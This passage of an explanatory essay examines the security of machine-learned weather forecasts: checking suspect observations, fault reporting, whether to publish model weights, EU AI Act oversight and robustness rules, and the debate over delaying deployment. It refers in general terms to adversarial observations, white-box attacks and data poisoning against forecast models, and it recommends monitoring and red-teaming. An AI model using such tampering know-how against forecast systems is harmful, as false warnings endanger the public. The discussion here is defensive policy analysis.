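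The centre could instead make two analyses, one from all the data and one from trusted sources only, and start an AI forecast from each. A large difference between the forecasts would show that they depend heavily on the less trusted data. If assimilation takes about 40% of a centre's computing, a second full analysis would add about another 40%. A learned system such as HealDA could make the second analysis in under a second, though its larger errors would hide small differences. The comparison still wouldn't show whether a storm that appears only in a less trusted satellite's data is real.

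### Human checks and fault reports

People noticed the Paris spikes, and Kuglitsch and colleagues cite the case in arguing for human oversight. But they also note that careful data checks take hours or days, while forecasts have to go out on schedule. Lecourrier.vn's *À Météo-France, des équipes mobilisées "H24" pour préparer prévisions et vigilances* (2026) describes the chief forecaster at Météo-France's forecasting centre in Toulouse preparing to send out the day's warning map as 4 p.m. approaches. If a suspicious reading arrives at 3:30, the forecaster can't wait for a technician to inspect the station.

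Staff also can't examine every alarm. At five minutes each, the 630 false alarms a day in the earlier example would take about 52 hours, the full working day of six or seven people. People are more useful for the few cases that software can't settle, such as when readings across a whole region change at once or two forecasts of a storm differ.

Fault reports work more slowly. A forecasting centre sees a station's departures within hours, but only the operator can visit the station, and the operator may not know that anything is wrong. The World Meteorological Organization runs a system in which several centres, including ECMWF, share their monitoring results so that regional offices can alert the national service responsible. If a repair takes two days and the centre makes four analyses a day, it will make eight analyses before the instrument works again. The centre therefore has to block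 the station at once. The operator then has to report what the technician found, so that the centre knows when to use the data again and whether to look for tampering at other stations.

Kuglitsch and colleagues want this communication to include everyone from station operators to the people who act on a forecast, and they argue that no organisation can protect the data alone. A warning to users matters most when the centre discovers a false observation after issuing the forecast, because an energy company may already have traded on the forecast.

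Stopping a system can cause harm. On 21 October 2026 Météo-France closed all its websites, including the one for weather warnings, while it examined a fix for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites (Boero, 2026, *Impossible d'accéder à Météo France*). This protected the sites from intruders, but nobody could read the warnings there. A centre that withholds a suspect forecast also leaves its users without information unless it has a substitute, such as a forecast from a physical model or the previous run.

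### Publishing model weights

Scientists need a neural network's parameters, also called its weights, to run and adapt the model, and white-box attackers need them too.

Publishing models has helped weather forecasting a great deal. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues credit four outside open-source models with building trust in learned forecasts and inspiring AIFS. NOAA built its AI ensemble on GraphCast's published weights. Researchers also used public models for their attacks on GenCast, GraphCast and FourCastNet. If the models had been secret, people willing to report these weaknesses might not have found them.

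Mahendran and colleagues acknowledge that publishing a model's weights can help attackers but do not consider it a problem in itself, because most attacks would still require a security breach. Their argument is reasonable as long as the input data are hard to alter. The weights become much more useful to an attacker who already controls a satellite or relay.

A forecasting service could publish an older version of its model and keep the operational weights private, though it can't withdraw weights that are already public. Publishing the older version would preserve much of the scientific benefit, but changes to observations calculated on one model sometimes work on a related one, and nobody has measured how much protection a round of further training adds. Keeping the detector private may be a better compromise, because outsiders could then study and improve the forecast model without being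 able to test altered observations against the detector.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest technical rules for "high-risk" systems, those whose failure could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. As set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

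- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override it
- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

For a warning service, halting a machine-learned forecast is safe only if another forecast can replace it. Awareness of automation bias is also hard to enforce, since a forecaster can know about the bias and still accept a plausible map just before a deadline. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal consequences of writing this psychological concept into law.

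The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the article suggests using backups and other redundancy. They must also resist outsiders' attempts to alter their output. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained components and adversarial examples, which include adversarial observations. The article sets no numerical limits, but the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks.

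The Act puts faults and attacks in separate paragraphs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning research often treats both as questions of robustness. The legal division is awkward for a forecasting centre, which can't tell from a reading of 22 °C whether a broken fan or a person with a heater caused it.

Mahendran and colleagues argue that the Act does not specifically regulate weather forecasting, because issuing weather warnings is a matter for sovereign states. They recommend that weather services adopt voluntary codes with similar requirements for oversight and security. Their paper is not a legal ruling, and it carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of the EU.

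Other forecasts may fall under the high-risk rules. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, these rules cover AI systems used as safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 also count a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health, safety or property, even if it has no safety purpose. An electricity demand forecast that automatically controls part of a grid might qualify, but one that only helps a trader buy power probably would not. The law firm McCann FitzGerald describes the conditions as narrow in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

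None of these requirements applies yet. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announcement gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

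### Should weather services have waited?

Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying the large-scale deployment of AI weather models unless forecasters can trust the sources of their data. But ECMWF and NOAA both put AI models into operation in 2025, and in 2026 ECMWF presented plans that tentatively scheduled version 3 of its AIFS model for the last quarter of that year.

Mahendran and colleagues are less alarmed, noting that nobody has observed these attacks on an operational system and that an attacker would need great expertise and sustained effort. They recommend continuous monitoring of the input, including tests for shifts in its distribution and comparisons with earlier states and neighbouring stations. They also recommend red-teaming, in which a service appoints people to attack its own system and report the weaknesses. Red-teaming is all the more important because, as they note,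 the field lacks standard benchmarks for evasion and poisoning. They wrote the paper under contract with ECMWF, and two of its three reviewers work there, so it is not an independent audit.

The absence of known attacks is limited evidence that none have happened, because a successful attack would look like an ordinary bad forecast, which a service might never investigate. But the experiments behind the call for delay altered the analysis rather than real observations.

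Delaying the AI forecasts would also have deprived users of their benefits every day to avoid an attack that may never come. ECMWF reports that its AI ensemble outperforms physical models by up to 20%, and CDO Magazine reports that NOAA's extends useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours. The services also kept the physical assimilation and the physical forecast, mainly for other reasons, but both limit the damage from false data.

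Kuglitsch and colleagues want defences at every stage, including station security, faster correction of records, and tools that explain forecasts and test their robustness. They do not ask weather services to withdraw their models. One of them, Jesper Dramsch, works on AIFS at ECMWF, so concern about sabotage also comes from inside the field. Keeping the models and adding defences seems the most practical position for today's systems, but no weather service appears to have published the results of a red-team exercise on its operational AI model, or a scheme for signing observations from instrument to forecast.

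The case for delay is stronger for models that forecast directly from observations, such as AI-DOP. A service that relied on one alone could no longer check its data against the physical background, and if it also retired its physical model, it would have no comparable second forecast. Before taking either step, it could reasonably require a successful test with deliberately corrupted observations.
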